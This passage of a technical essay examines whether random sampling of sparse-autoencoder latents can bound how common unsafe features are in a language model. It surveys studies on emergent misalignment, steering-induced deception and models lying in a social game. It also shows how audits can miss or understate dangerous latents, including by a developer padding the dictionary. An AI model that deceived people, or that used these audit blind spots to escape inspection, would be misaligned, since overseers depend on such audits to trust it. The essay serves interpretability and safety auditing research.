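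Later work has found similar latents in smaller models that anyone can download. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a partial replication on one Llama and one Qwen model, reports that removing ten of 131,072 latents reduced the rate of misaligned answers significantly, though not to zero. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the test to four models, with about 30 hand-picked candidate latents in each. Steering with a candidate produced misalignment in 20% of cases. One latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

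Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents per model, drawn from the 200 whose activation had risen most. In the three models for which they give averages, steering with the random latents produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. Strong effects were therefore rare even in a pool already narrowed by a search.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment during training. They chose 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added a penalty whenever training on bad advice pushed these latents in the misaligned direction. Averaged over six subjects, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and increased incoherent answers by about 3 percentage points. Penalising random latents did not have this effect.

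### Evidence that behaviour is spread more widely

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results also show that 20 latents were not the whole mechanism. When they trained the model for longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. They repeated their search on that model and found new latents in the same layer that could steer misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. They explain that the model found other routes around the penalised latents, which suggests that a dictionary can hold many more latents capable of carrying a behaviour than a search first finds.

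OpenAI's later work also adds to the original ten latents. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a given answer, because the latents whose activation changes most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Their top 100 included more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at latents that became less active after the bad training. Restoring the one that had fallen most, which fires on explanatory, instructional text, brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model. A count of unsafe latents would omit this one because the danger comes from its being less active.

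Some researchers locate the behaviour in directions rather than in individual latents. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, extracted without a dictionary. Removing these directions throughout training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. A dictionary might represent a few such directions with a few latents or with many. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives an idea of how many by breaking down the directions that steer five traits, including autonomy and persistence, into the latents of a dictionary of 16,384. Depending on the trait, half of a direction's squared length came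 from 48 to 113 latents, and 90% from 228 to 462.

Random sampling is much more likely to detect a dangerous behaviour if several hundred latents carry it and each looks unsafe when someone reads it. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 462 of them unsafe, a sample of 100 would include at least one unsafe latent about 94% of the time. But a latent that contributes a small share of a direction may have an ordinary meaning. If all the contributing latents have ordinary meanings, inspectors could read the whole dictionary without finding an unsafe one, even though the combination is dangerous. Evidence that a behaviour is spread across many latents therefore supports sampling only if inspectors can recognise the individual latents as unsafe.

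### Families of related latents

The best defence of random sampling starts from this point. Since large dictionaries split concepts, a dangerous concept may appear as a family of $m$ latents, each of which meets the criterion for being unsafe. Inspectors need to draw only one member to discover that the concept is there. The chance that they do is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{m}$$

For a dictionary with 12 million live latents, this gives:

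| Latents in the family | 1,000 inspected | 10,000 inspected | 100,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 8% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 57% | over 99.9% |

Sampling would be useful if the family had a thousand latents, because about 36,000 clean inspections would then exclude the whole family at 95% confidence, and a well-funded laboratory could afford that many. If inspectors also knew that every dangerous concept had at least $m$ latents, a sample that bounded the number of unsafe latents below $m$ would imply that there were none. For a clean sample of 1,000, though, $m$ would have to be above 36,000.

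The known families are far smaller. Excluding a family the size of the eleven San Francisco latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take about 2.9 million clean inspections. In the OpenAI study, several of the ten latents concerned sarcasm, but only one was described as a toxic persona. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) searched Gemma-3-4B-IT for latents that make the model drop a role and speak as its usual assistant self. It found four in a dictionary of about 65,000 latents at layer 9, and none at layers 17 or 22. Strict filters may have removed other members, but the result shows that a family's size can depend on the layer inspected.

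The number of latents that represent a concept also depends on how the dictionary was trained, and a bigger dictionary does not always produce more of them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries of different sizes for the same model. In two common types of sparse autoencoder, a latent for retriever dogs stayed almost unchanged as the dictionary grew, while the study's own method replaced it with several latents for different visual attributes. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds that the effect of removing a latent that fires on a single word also depends on the type of autoencoder. Removing such a latent destroys the model's prediction of the word with one type, but the model recovers almost immediately with another.

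To justify a minimum family size, researchers would need to measure families in a dictionary of the same kind and size as the one under audit, at the same layer. They could train copies of the model to have known dangerous behaviours and count every latent that meets the criterion. The smallest family would matter more than the average, because the sample could miss a single small one. The test concepts would also have to be typical of the dangers that concern the auditors. This is difficult because the concepts researchers already know about probably have large families, which are easier to find.

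By the rule of three, researchers would need 59 randomly chosen dangerous concepts, all with families of 100 or more, to say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of dangerous concepts have families that large. Nobody has a list of dangerous concepts to sample from at random, and even this result would allow up to one concept in twenty to have a smaller family.

### What directed search adds

The OpenAI study shows how much more a directed search can find than a random sample. The 1,000 candidates with the largest rise in activation contained all ten of the final latents, while a random 1,000 would have contained 0.005 of them on average. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared removing random latents with removing latents that both predicted whether a statement was true and had a strong estimated influence on the model's answer. Removing 16 selected latents flipped 13% of the model's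 true-or-false answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing random latents flipped 1%.

Each kind of search requires a starting point. Searching by prompts requires an idea of the danger, and the latents that fire most strongly may not be the ones that matter. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latent for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was only the 70th most active. Three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution, though Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. Attribution requires examples of the behaviour, such as the 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used.

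Inspectors who have found one unsafe latent can check others with similar directions. This could have worked in the OpenAI study, where the leading latents were more similar to one another than random latents are. Comparing two models requires a version without the problem, which may not exist if the model picked up the behaviour early in training. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could grade it easily and had changed the model only briefly.

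A search gives no upper bound on how many latents remain, however many it finds, because some may have had no chance of being found. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents by their activity on the training examples instead of the 44 evaluation prompts, the toxic persona latent was still in the top 100, but two of the ten latents fell out of the top 1,000. A team with only the training examples would have missed those two and had no way of knowing it.

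Agreement between searches can't rule out a rare unsafe feature either. Vetter and colleagues found four latents in the Llama model that produced misalignment, and three of them matched latents on the earlier replication's list of ten. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population. If they mark ten animals and three of the next four they catch are marked, the population is probably about 13. The estimate assumes that the two catches are independent. These two searches used similar methods on the same kind of model, so they would tend to find and miss the same latents, and the true number of such latents could be much higher than 13.

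### Reporting a search and a sample together

An audit can use a search to establish a minimum number of unsafe latents and a random sample to set an upper bound, as long as it keeps the two counts separate. Suppose a search picks out 5,000 candidates from the 12 million live latents, and inspectors read all of them and find 40 unsafe. They then draw 1,000 at random from the remaining latents and find none unsafe. The audit can state that the dictionary contains at least 40 unsafe latents and, at 95% confidence, no more than about 36,000. The upper figure is the sample's bound on the remaining latents plus the 40 found by the search.

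Pooling the two sets would make unsafe latents look too common or too rare, depending on what the search found. With 40 unsafe latents among 6,000 inspected, the apparent rate is 0.67%, which mostly reflects where the search looked. If the search had found nothing, the pooled set would be 6,000 safe latents and the bound would appear to be 0.05%, one-sixth of what the random sample can support. Latents drawn at random from a search's list do not belong in the random sample either. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), for example, collects 112 latents that switched a model between revealing and hiding a secret key when steered, and compares the ten most common with random groups of ten from the rest of the list.

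The sample's unsafe count includes only latents drawn at random, even when a draw leads to a search. If inspectors draw one unsafe latent and then find 20 more by looking at its neighbours, the count is still one, and the other 20 belong with the search results. An unsafe latent that a search has already found still counts if it is in the sampling frame and comes up in the random draw.

If one of the 1,000 random latents outside the candidate list turns out to be unsafe, the upper bound on the number of unsafe latents outside the list rises to about 57,000. The same result also gives a lower bound of 600, at 95% confidence. A single unsafe latent in the sample would therefore be strong evidence that the search was far from complete, although finding none would not prove that it was complete.

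## Deciding whether a sampled feature is unsafe

The bounds so far assume that inspectors correctly judge every latent they read. To do so, inspectors need a criterion for "unsafe" and a reliable way to tell whether a latent meets it. Changing either can change the bound by more than a larger sample would.

### Topic, steering and ordinary use

Inspectors could count a latent as unsafe if it fires on text about deception (a topic criterion), if forcing it on makes the model deceive (a steering criterion), or if the model's deception in normal use depends on it (an ordinary-use criterion).

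Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for treacherous turns meets the topic criterion. It fires strongly on comments about a company that goes back on its promises once a deal closes, and about prosecutors who don't have to keep their word.

The unsafe-code latent, which normally fires on security vulnerabilities, also meets the steering criterion. When Templeton and colleagues held it at five times its observed maximum, the model wrote a buffer overflow, a bug that lets data spill past the memory set aside for it. The model did not write the bug without steering. Steering the secrecy latent in the same way made the model plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

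Steering a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation made the model alternate between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that this does not mean the model would say racist things in normal operation. A criterion based on steering therefore has to specify the steering strength.

Applying the ordinary-use criterion can even reverse a verdict based on topic. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse, so it meets the topic criterion. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this latent had the highest attribution for the word "cannot" in the model's refusal. An auditor who counted it as unsafe and removed it might make the model more likely to help with such requests.

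Templeton and colleagues warn that the existence of such latents alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. They think it is more useful to ask when the latents activate. The toxic persona latent in the OpenAI study comes closest to meeting the ordinary-use criterion, because steering away from it suppressed misalignment that the model showed without steering.

A latent labelled "deception" may meet neither of the stricter criteria. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a social game where lying about their secret role would help them win. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies, although one for secrecy activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, and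 the model kept lying, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas. These results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model. They could mean that the labels were wrong or that the lying depended on many latents at once.

### How the criterion changes the count

Suppose 12 of 1,000 randomly sampled latents fire mainly on harmful subjects. Three of the 12 produce harmful behaviour when steered, and none drives such behaviour in ordinary use. If no other latent in the sample meets any of the criteria, the upper bound is 1.9% under the topic criterion, 0.77% under the steering criterion and 0.30% under the ordinary-use criterion. All three bounds are correct, but each applies to a different population of unsafe latents.

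The ordinary-use criterion is closest to what a safety auditor wants to know, but it is the hardest to apply. Inspectors must find inputs on which the model misbehaves, then show that turning the latent down reduces the misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves only in situations that nobody has tried, every latent will pass. The topic criterion is easier to apply, but it will flag many harmless latents. A report that no sampled latent was unsafe is hard to interpret unless it states the criterion used, so an audit could fix all three criteria in advance and publish a bound for each, or grade latents by level of concern.

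### How software labels a latent

Language models write most labels. Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model under study and save passages on which the latent fires. A language model, the explainer, reads some of these passages, with the activating words marked, and writes a short explanation. Another model, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict the latent's behaviour on passages the explainer has not seen. Finally, researchers can steer the model to check whether the latent has the effect its explanation suggests.

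EleutherAI, a research group that released free software for this work in 2024, compares several kinds of score. In detection, the scorer receives a mixture of passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some words marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, it predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

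At July 2024 prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could explain a million latents for about $3,400. Scoring each explanation on five passages would add $2,540 by detection or fuzzing, or $96,000 by simulation. Explaining all 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and scoring the explanations by detection or fuzzing would therefore have cost about $71,000. A large laboratory could afford that, so the accuracy of the labels is a bigger obstacle than their price.

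*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses two further tests of a latent's explanation. For the input score, a language model writes five texts that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the explanation passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. For the output score, researchers amplify the latent and check whether the model's answers change as the explanation predicts.

Some latents can be understood only by their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI describes one in the language model Pythia that fires on unrelated function words and punctuation marks, but makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. An unsafe latent of this kind would look meaningless to an inspector who read only the activating text.

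### Why a high score can mislead

EleutherAI found that explanations of a latent based only on the passages that activate it most strongly were too narrow, and predicted its other activations less well than explanations based on passages from its whole activation range. If a latent fires most strongly on spy fiction and more weakly on real instructions for evading the police, an inspector who reads only the top passages will probably label it as fiction. Researchers still score latents from their top passages. For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) draws 100 latents at random from those that pass two filters and has GPT-4o rate each one this way.

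Explanations can also be too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is wrong, but a scorer could still do well with it because few randomly chosen passages contain "stop" in other contexts.

Some scores hardly depend on the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. In the tests for the small language model GPT-2, wrongly marked passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 for correctly marked ones. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the wrong passages had, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838.

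The explanations were still informative. On passages Chen built without such clues, a scorer given the right explanations made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.331 with the latents' activations. With shuffled explanations, the average correlation was 0.013. Chen did not show that published rankings of latents are wrong, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence that a particular label is correct.

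van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring with different texts, random draws, explainers and wordings. In both language models they tested, these choices together affected the scores more than the type of dictionary did. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but scores for individual latents did not. On three of the four measures, the ten best latents from one random draw of passages overlapped with the ten best from another draw about as much as chance would predict. An audit that trusted only high-scoring labels could end up trusting a different set of latents each time.

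An average score also doesn't measure accuracy on unsafe latents specifically. If 1% of latents are unsafe, a labeller could miss all of them and still label 99% of the dictionary correctly.

### When matching text does not activate the latent

An inspector might test a label by writing text that matches it and checking whether the latent fires. The latent may not fire even if the label describes the known activations well. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave passages that activated a latent to a language model and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of new passages that activated it. They used no written explanation, so a bad label could not cause low sensitivity.

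Of 10,000 latents drawn from a dictionary of one million for the model Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 passed the filters. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those high scorers fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges, who did not know the source of each passage, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

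One known cause is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a mathematics latent may not activate on algebra because a separate algebra latent does. Similarly, a latent labelled "harmful requests" may activate on only some harmful requests, so its failure to activate on a test prompt does not prove the label wrong. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries, 0.85 to 0.87 with one million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. They did not measure the sensitivity of rare latents.

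### Safe-SAIL

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) labelled latents specifically for safety in *Safe-SAIL*. They trained dictionaries on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and published explanations for 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence or terror. The 309 latents about pornography come from five layers spread through the model.

To find candidates, the team built 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, one query contained a risky concept, and the other was a language model's rewrite that removed the concept and changed as little else as possible. A latent qualified if more than 75% of the queries that activated it contained the concept and it fired on more than 20% of the queries containing the concept. This search was targeted and selected latents by topic, so it cannot show how common unsafe latents are. The categories reflect the team's view of risk. In one "politics"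 pair, the rewrite replaces a member of the Church of Almighty God, which the team classes as a cult, with a Baptist. Another auditor might not count latents about religion or politics as unsafe.

Explanation quality depended heavily on the explainer. Weng and colleagues scored the explanations by simulation and considered latents with a correlation above 0.2 interpretable to people.

| Explainer | Average correlation | Share above 0.2 |
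|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |

Even with the best explainer, about a fifth of the latents missed this modest threshold. The team had selected all the latents for a clear link to a safety topic, so a larger share of a random sample might miss it.

To save money, Weng and colleagues split each text into eight segments and had the scorer predict only whether each segment would activate the latent. This cut the scorer's output by about 55%, and the results had a correlation of 0.8 with token-by-token scores. They do not give a total cost in dollars.

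The number of safety latents also depended on how the team trained the dictionary. At one site in layer 17, they found 366 when the dictionary allowed 20 latents to fire at once, 1,160 when it allowed 200, and none when it allowed 2,000. Each dictionary had 20,480 latents, so the fraction that were safety latents ranged from zero to 5.7%. The team trained these dictionaries on text about the four risk areas, which probably increased the counts.

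They steered with only two of the 1,758 latents, so the other 1,756 have met only the topic criterion. The model gave unsafe answers to 22% of test queries with a pornography latent switched off and to 74% at the highest steering strength. But its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 49.8% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A profanity latent raised abusive answers in English from zero to 98%, while the MMLU score fell to 38%. Both latents meet a steering criterion, but the comparison does not show how much either contributes to unsafe answers when nobody intervenes.

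Some of these latents may help the model refuse. When Weng and colleagues gave the model an English request about selling a child for sex, latents for sexual exploitation and trafficking fired and the model refused. When the request was in Hindi, several of these latents fired weakly or not at all, and the model gave a harmful answer. This is only a correlation, but it fits the refusal example from Claude 3 Sonnet. The catalogue does not cover deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

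### Correcting the bound for missed latents

Let $d$ be the detection rate, the chance that inspection flags a latent that really is unsafe. If inspectors never flag a safe latent, a random draw produces a flag with probability $dp$ instead of $p$. The chance of no flags in $n$ draws is therefore $(1-dp)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$p_U=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{d}$$

If inspectors detect 60% of unsafe latents and flag none in a sample of 1,000, the upper bound on the share of unsafe latents is 0.50%, compared with 0.30% under perfect detection. The bound rises to 1.0% at a detection rate of 30% and to 3.0% at 10%. If inspectors flag some latents, they can likewise divide the Clopper-Pearson bound by the detection rate $d$.

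A larger sample can make up for missed unsafe latents when bounding the fraction of latents that are unsafe, but it can't rule out a single unsafe latent. An inspector with a 60% detection rate would miss a lone unsafe latent 40% of the time, even after reading the whole dictionary. Having two inspectors read each latent would raise the detection rate to 84% if their errors were independent, but two language models that read the same passages would probably miss many of the same latents.

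### Correcting for false alarms

Inspectors also flag some safe latents. If $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the fraction of safe latents that they wrongly flag, the expected fraction of flagged latents is

$$q=dp+f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

Suppose inspectors catch 60% of unsafe latents and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. If they flag 20 of 1,000 sampled latents, the estimated prevalence of unsafe latents is (2% − 1%) / (60% − 1%), or 1.7%. Replacing the observed 2% with its upper bound, 2.9%, gives an upper bound on prevalence of 3.2%.

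The correction is risky when flags are rare. False alarms alone should produce ten flags, so if the same inspectors flag only five latents, the estimate is negative and the upper bound is 0.08%, lower than for a perfect inspector who finds nothing. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.5% instead of 1%, the bound rises to 0.92%. Unless they had measured the false-alarm rate very precisely, cautious auditors would treat every flag as correct, which gives a bound of 1.7%.

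People can also recheck the flagged latents in a sample, but a whole dictionary would have too many to recheck. If a program with these error rates were run on 12 million latents, ten of them unsafe, it would flag about six of the unsafe ones and 120,000 safe ones.

### Latents that nobody can explain

Some latents fire on passages with no apparent pattern. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts each gave a final category by hand to only about 100 of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, and a simple classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Between 45 and 51% of the latents were categorised as well explained and between 43 and 46% as noise. These figures are rough because most of the categories came from the classifier.

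An unexplained latent may still be unsafe. It might have a clear effect on the output, like the Pythia latent for "she" and "her", or respond to something that the inspectors did not recognise. If inspectors find 700 of 1,000 sampled latents safe and cannot explain the other 300, then in the worst case all 300 are unsafe, and the upper bound on the unsafe share of the dictionary is about 32%. If 450 are unexplained, a share close to the experts' estimates of noise, the bound is about 48%.

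Studying a few of the unexplained latents more closely can lower this figure considerably. Suppose inspectors choose 50 of the 300 at random, study them thoroughly with methods that include steering, and correctly find that all 50 are safe. After allowing for sampling error at each stage, the upper bound on the share of unsafe latents in the whole dictionary falls to about 3%. That is still ten times the bound for a sample in which every latent had a clear and harmless explanation.

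### Measuring the detection rate

To measure their detection rate, inspectors can add latents whose effects researchers have established by experiment, such as the ten in the OpenAI study, to the random sample without telling the judges which ones they are. These planted latents would not count toward the bound. Those with harmless descriptions would test whether the procedure catches a latent whose danger is not obvious from its text. If the judges cannot explain a planted latent, it counts as a miss. The test should exclude any latents the team used to develop the judges' instructions.

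The study by Kim and colleagues is a useful example, although it tested for noisy latents rather than unsafe ones. One of the researchers spent about eight hours labelling 233 latents with help from Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing the experts' labels. Measured against these reference labels, the experts identified 67 to 87% of the noisy latents. An automatic rule based on interpretability scores identified 10% of them and classed 58% as well explained. The reference labels are also judgements, so a safety audit would need stronger evidence of what each test latent does.

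Artificial test cases avoid that problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses 80 synthetic features. The program that generates each feature also determines its correct explanation. Each scoring method must choose between that explanation and one that names the same trigger but reverses which of two scenes activates the feature more strongly. A similar test for unsafe latents would have answers that are known for certain, but inspectors might do better or worse on real latents.

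The number of test latents also affects the bound. If inspectors catch 30 of 50, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 45%. With this uncertainty and random sampling error both included, 1,000 sampled latents with no flags give an upper bound of about 0.8% at 95% confidence. If inspectors catch 300 of 500, the same proportion, the bound falls to 0.66%.

These calculations assume that the test latents are as hard to recognise as the unsafe latents still in the dictionary. The test latents are probably easier to recognise, because researchers tend to discover latents with clear labels and strong effects. Models trained to have known bad behaviours could supply harder cases, if researchers remove latents one at a time to find the ones responsible before anyone reads their labels.

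## Which features the sample can and cannot represent

Even if inspectors judge every sampled latent correctly, the bound applies only to the dictionary's latents, not to all of the model's features. Training the dictionary differently on the same model can change the fraction of latents that are unsafe. The dictionary also has no latents for many of the model's features, so a sample cannot include them.

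### Dead latents in the denominator

Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a very small language model. On 100 million examples, 168 of the latents never fired, and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. The team excluded both groups from its later analyses, reducing the denominator to 3,636.

Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a larger share of dead latents: about 2% in the dictionary of one million latents, 35% in that of four million and 65% in that of 34 million. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

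If inspectors draw 1,000 latents from the full list of 34 million and find none unsafe, the bound for the full list is 0.30%. But only about 350 of the 1,000 will be live, so the bound for live latents is about 0.85%. That bound allows as many as 100,000 unsafe live latents, compared with about 36,000 if all 1,000 draws had been live.

Inspectors can avoid this dilution by sampling only live latents, but whether a latent counts as live depends on the test set. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in a test of 10 million tokens, the length Templeton and colleagues used. Inspectors could therefore discard a latent for a rare trigger phrase as dead. They have no activating text to read for latents that don't fire in the test, so an audit should report these as unjudged instead of counting them as safe.

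Many dead latents are probably failures of training. If the weighted sum behind a latent's activation is negative on every training input, small changes to the weights leave the activation at zero, so training has no signal with which to revive the latent. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data made from 1,024 known features. When the features pointed in similar directions, a common type of autoencoder lost over 95% of its latents, and a redesigned type lost about 41%. The tests left out the extra training terms that researchers normally add to revive dead latents, so 95% is not typical. But many features were still unlearned, so a high share of dead latents does not mean that there are no more features to find.

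### Splitting and duplicates

An imaginary dictionary has 10,000 live latents, of which 100 are unsafe. The table gives the prevalence of unsafe latents after several changes to the dictionary, none of which alters the model.

| Change to the dictionary | Unsafe latents | All latents | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 dead latents added | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
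| Each safe latent split into five | 100 | 49,600 | 0.2% |
| One duplicate of each unsafe latent added | 200 | 10,100 | 2.0% |
| Each unsafe latent split into five | 500 | 10,400 | 4.8% |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. A developer could deliberately lower the figure by padding the dictionary, but ordinary training choices also change the count.

Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters, one on digits and one on strings that encode ordinary text. In another of their dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

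Shi and colleagues cite a more extreme case. One dictionary used 593 latents to represent a single direction that had almost no effect on what the model did, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. An inspector would presumably have counted all 593 as safe.

A property that varies in both directions from a middle value can also take up two latents, one for each direction, because activations cannot be negative. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out when this happens in a simple one-dimensional case. A variable active on fewer than half of inputs gets one latent, and a variable active more often gets an opposite pair.

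### Why absorption pays

Splitting and absorption both follow from the penalty on activations. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "labrador" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activations on a text about a labrador contain both at strength 1. If the dictionary has a separate latent for each direction, both fire at strength 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the labrador latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same activations by itself at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. The dog latent then fires only on other dogs.

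As with "dog" and "labrador", a latent for "invented academic reference" can absorb part of a more general latent for "false statement to the user". The false-statement latent then does not fire on invented references, and the reference latent includes the false-statement direction. An inspector who labels the reference latent "academic references" will count it as safe. If specific latents absorb every case of the general concept, the false-statement latent disappears, and the count of unsafe latents falls or rises depending on how many of the specific latents inspectors recognise as unsafe.

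Dorrell proves a stronger result for dictionaries trained with this penalty. In the best possible dictionary, no latent fires only when another one does, unless the two point in the same direction. A general latent and a specific one nested inside it are therefore unstable. Dorrell also shows that with unlimited latents, splitting continues until each distinct direction in the data has its own latent. On this account, a concept has no natural number of latents, so prevalence has no natural value.

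Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Some general latents disappeared as the dictionary grew and then came back. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate at first, then more accurate again at the largest sizes. This drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents at once as the largest, which suggests that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few latents at once.

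The two accounts may be compatible, because they concern different training rules. Dorrell analyses a penalty on total activation, which is higher when two latents are used instead of one. Peng and colleagues fix the number of latents that may fire and do not penalise their strength, so a general and a specific latent can fire together if the limit allows both. If so, an auditor would get more stable counts from a dictionary trained with a fixed number of latents, although nobody appears to have tested this for unsafe latents.

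### Concepts with no latent of their own

Some concepts have no latent. To check whether a concept had one, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

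Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. The team studied 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, this frequency is about one mention in every 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents to have the same chance.

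Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection is roughly $1/n$ times as common as the first. A dictionary that learned the $n$ most common concepts would then include concepts with frequencies down to around $1/n$.

The rule comes from concepts with a single unambiguous name. Dangerous behaviours seldom have one, so nobody knows what the threshold is for them. A large dictionary should include a latent for deception in general, which is common in fiction and journalism, but it could easily have none for a plan to mislead a particular kind of safety test, which is much rarer in text.

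A combination of latents may represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Ordinary latents could represent a dangerous concept in the same way, without any one of them looking dangerous.

The team had no estimate of how many features the layer contains, but thought it quite likely that the dictionary had orders of magnitude fewer. They expected that extracting every feature from every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

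### A test with known features

Nobody has a full list of a real model's features to measure coverage against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, to match the number of features and the sparsity of the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, which is an angle of at most 37 degrees.

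In one version of the test, feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million data points to six in a hundred. Each of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43%.

The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If they had been exactly the top 9%, each would have been present in more than 2.6% of data points. If 32 of the 3,200 features (1%) were unsafe and each appeared in one data point in a thousand, inspectors could read all 3,200 latents of such a dictionary and find nothing unsafe.

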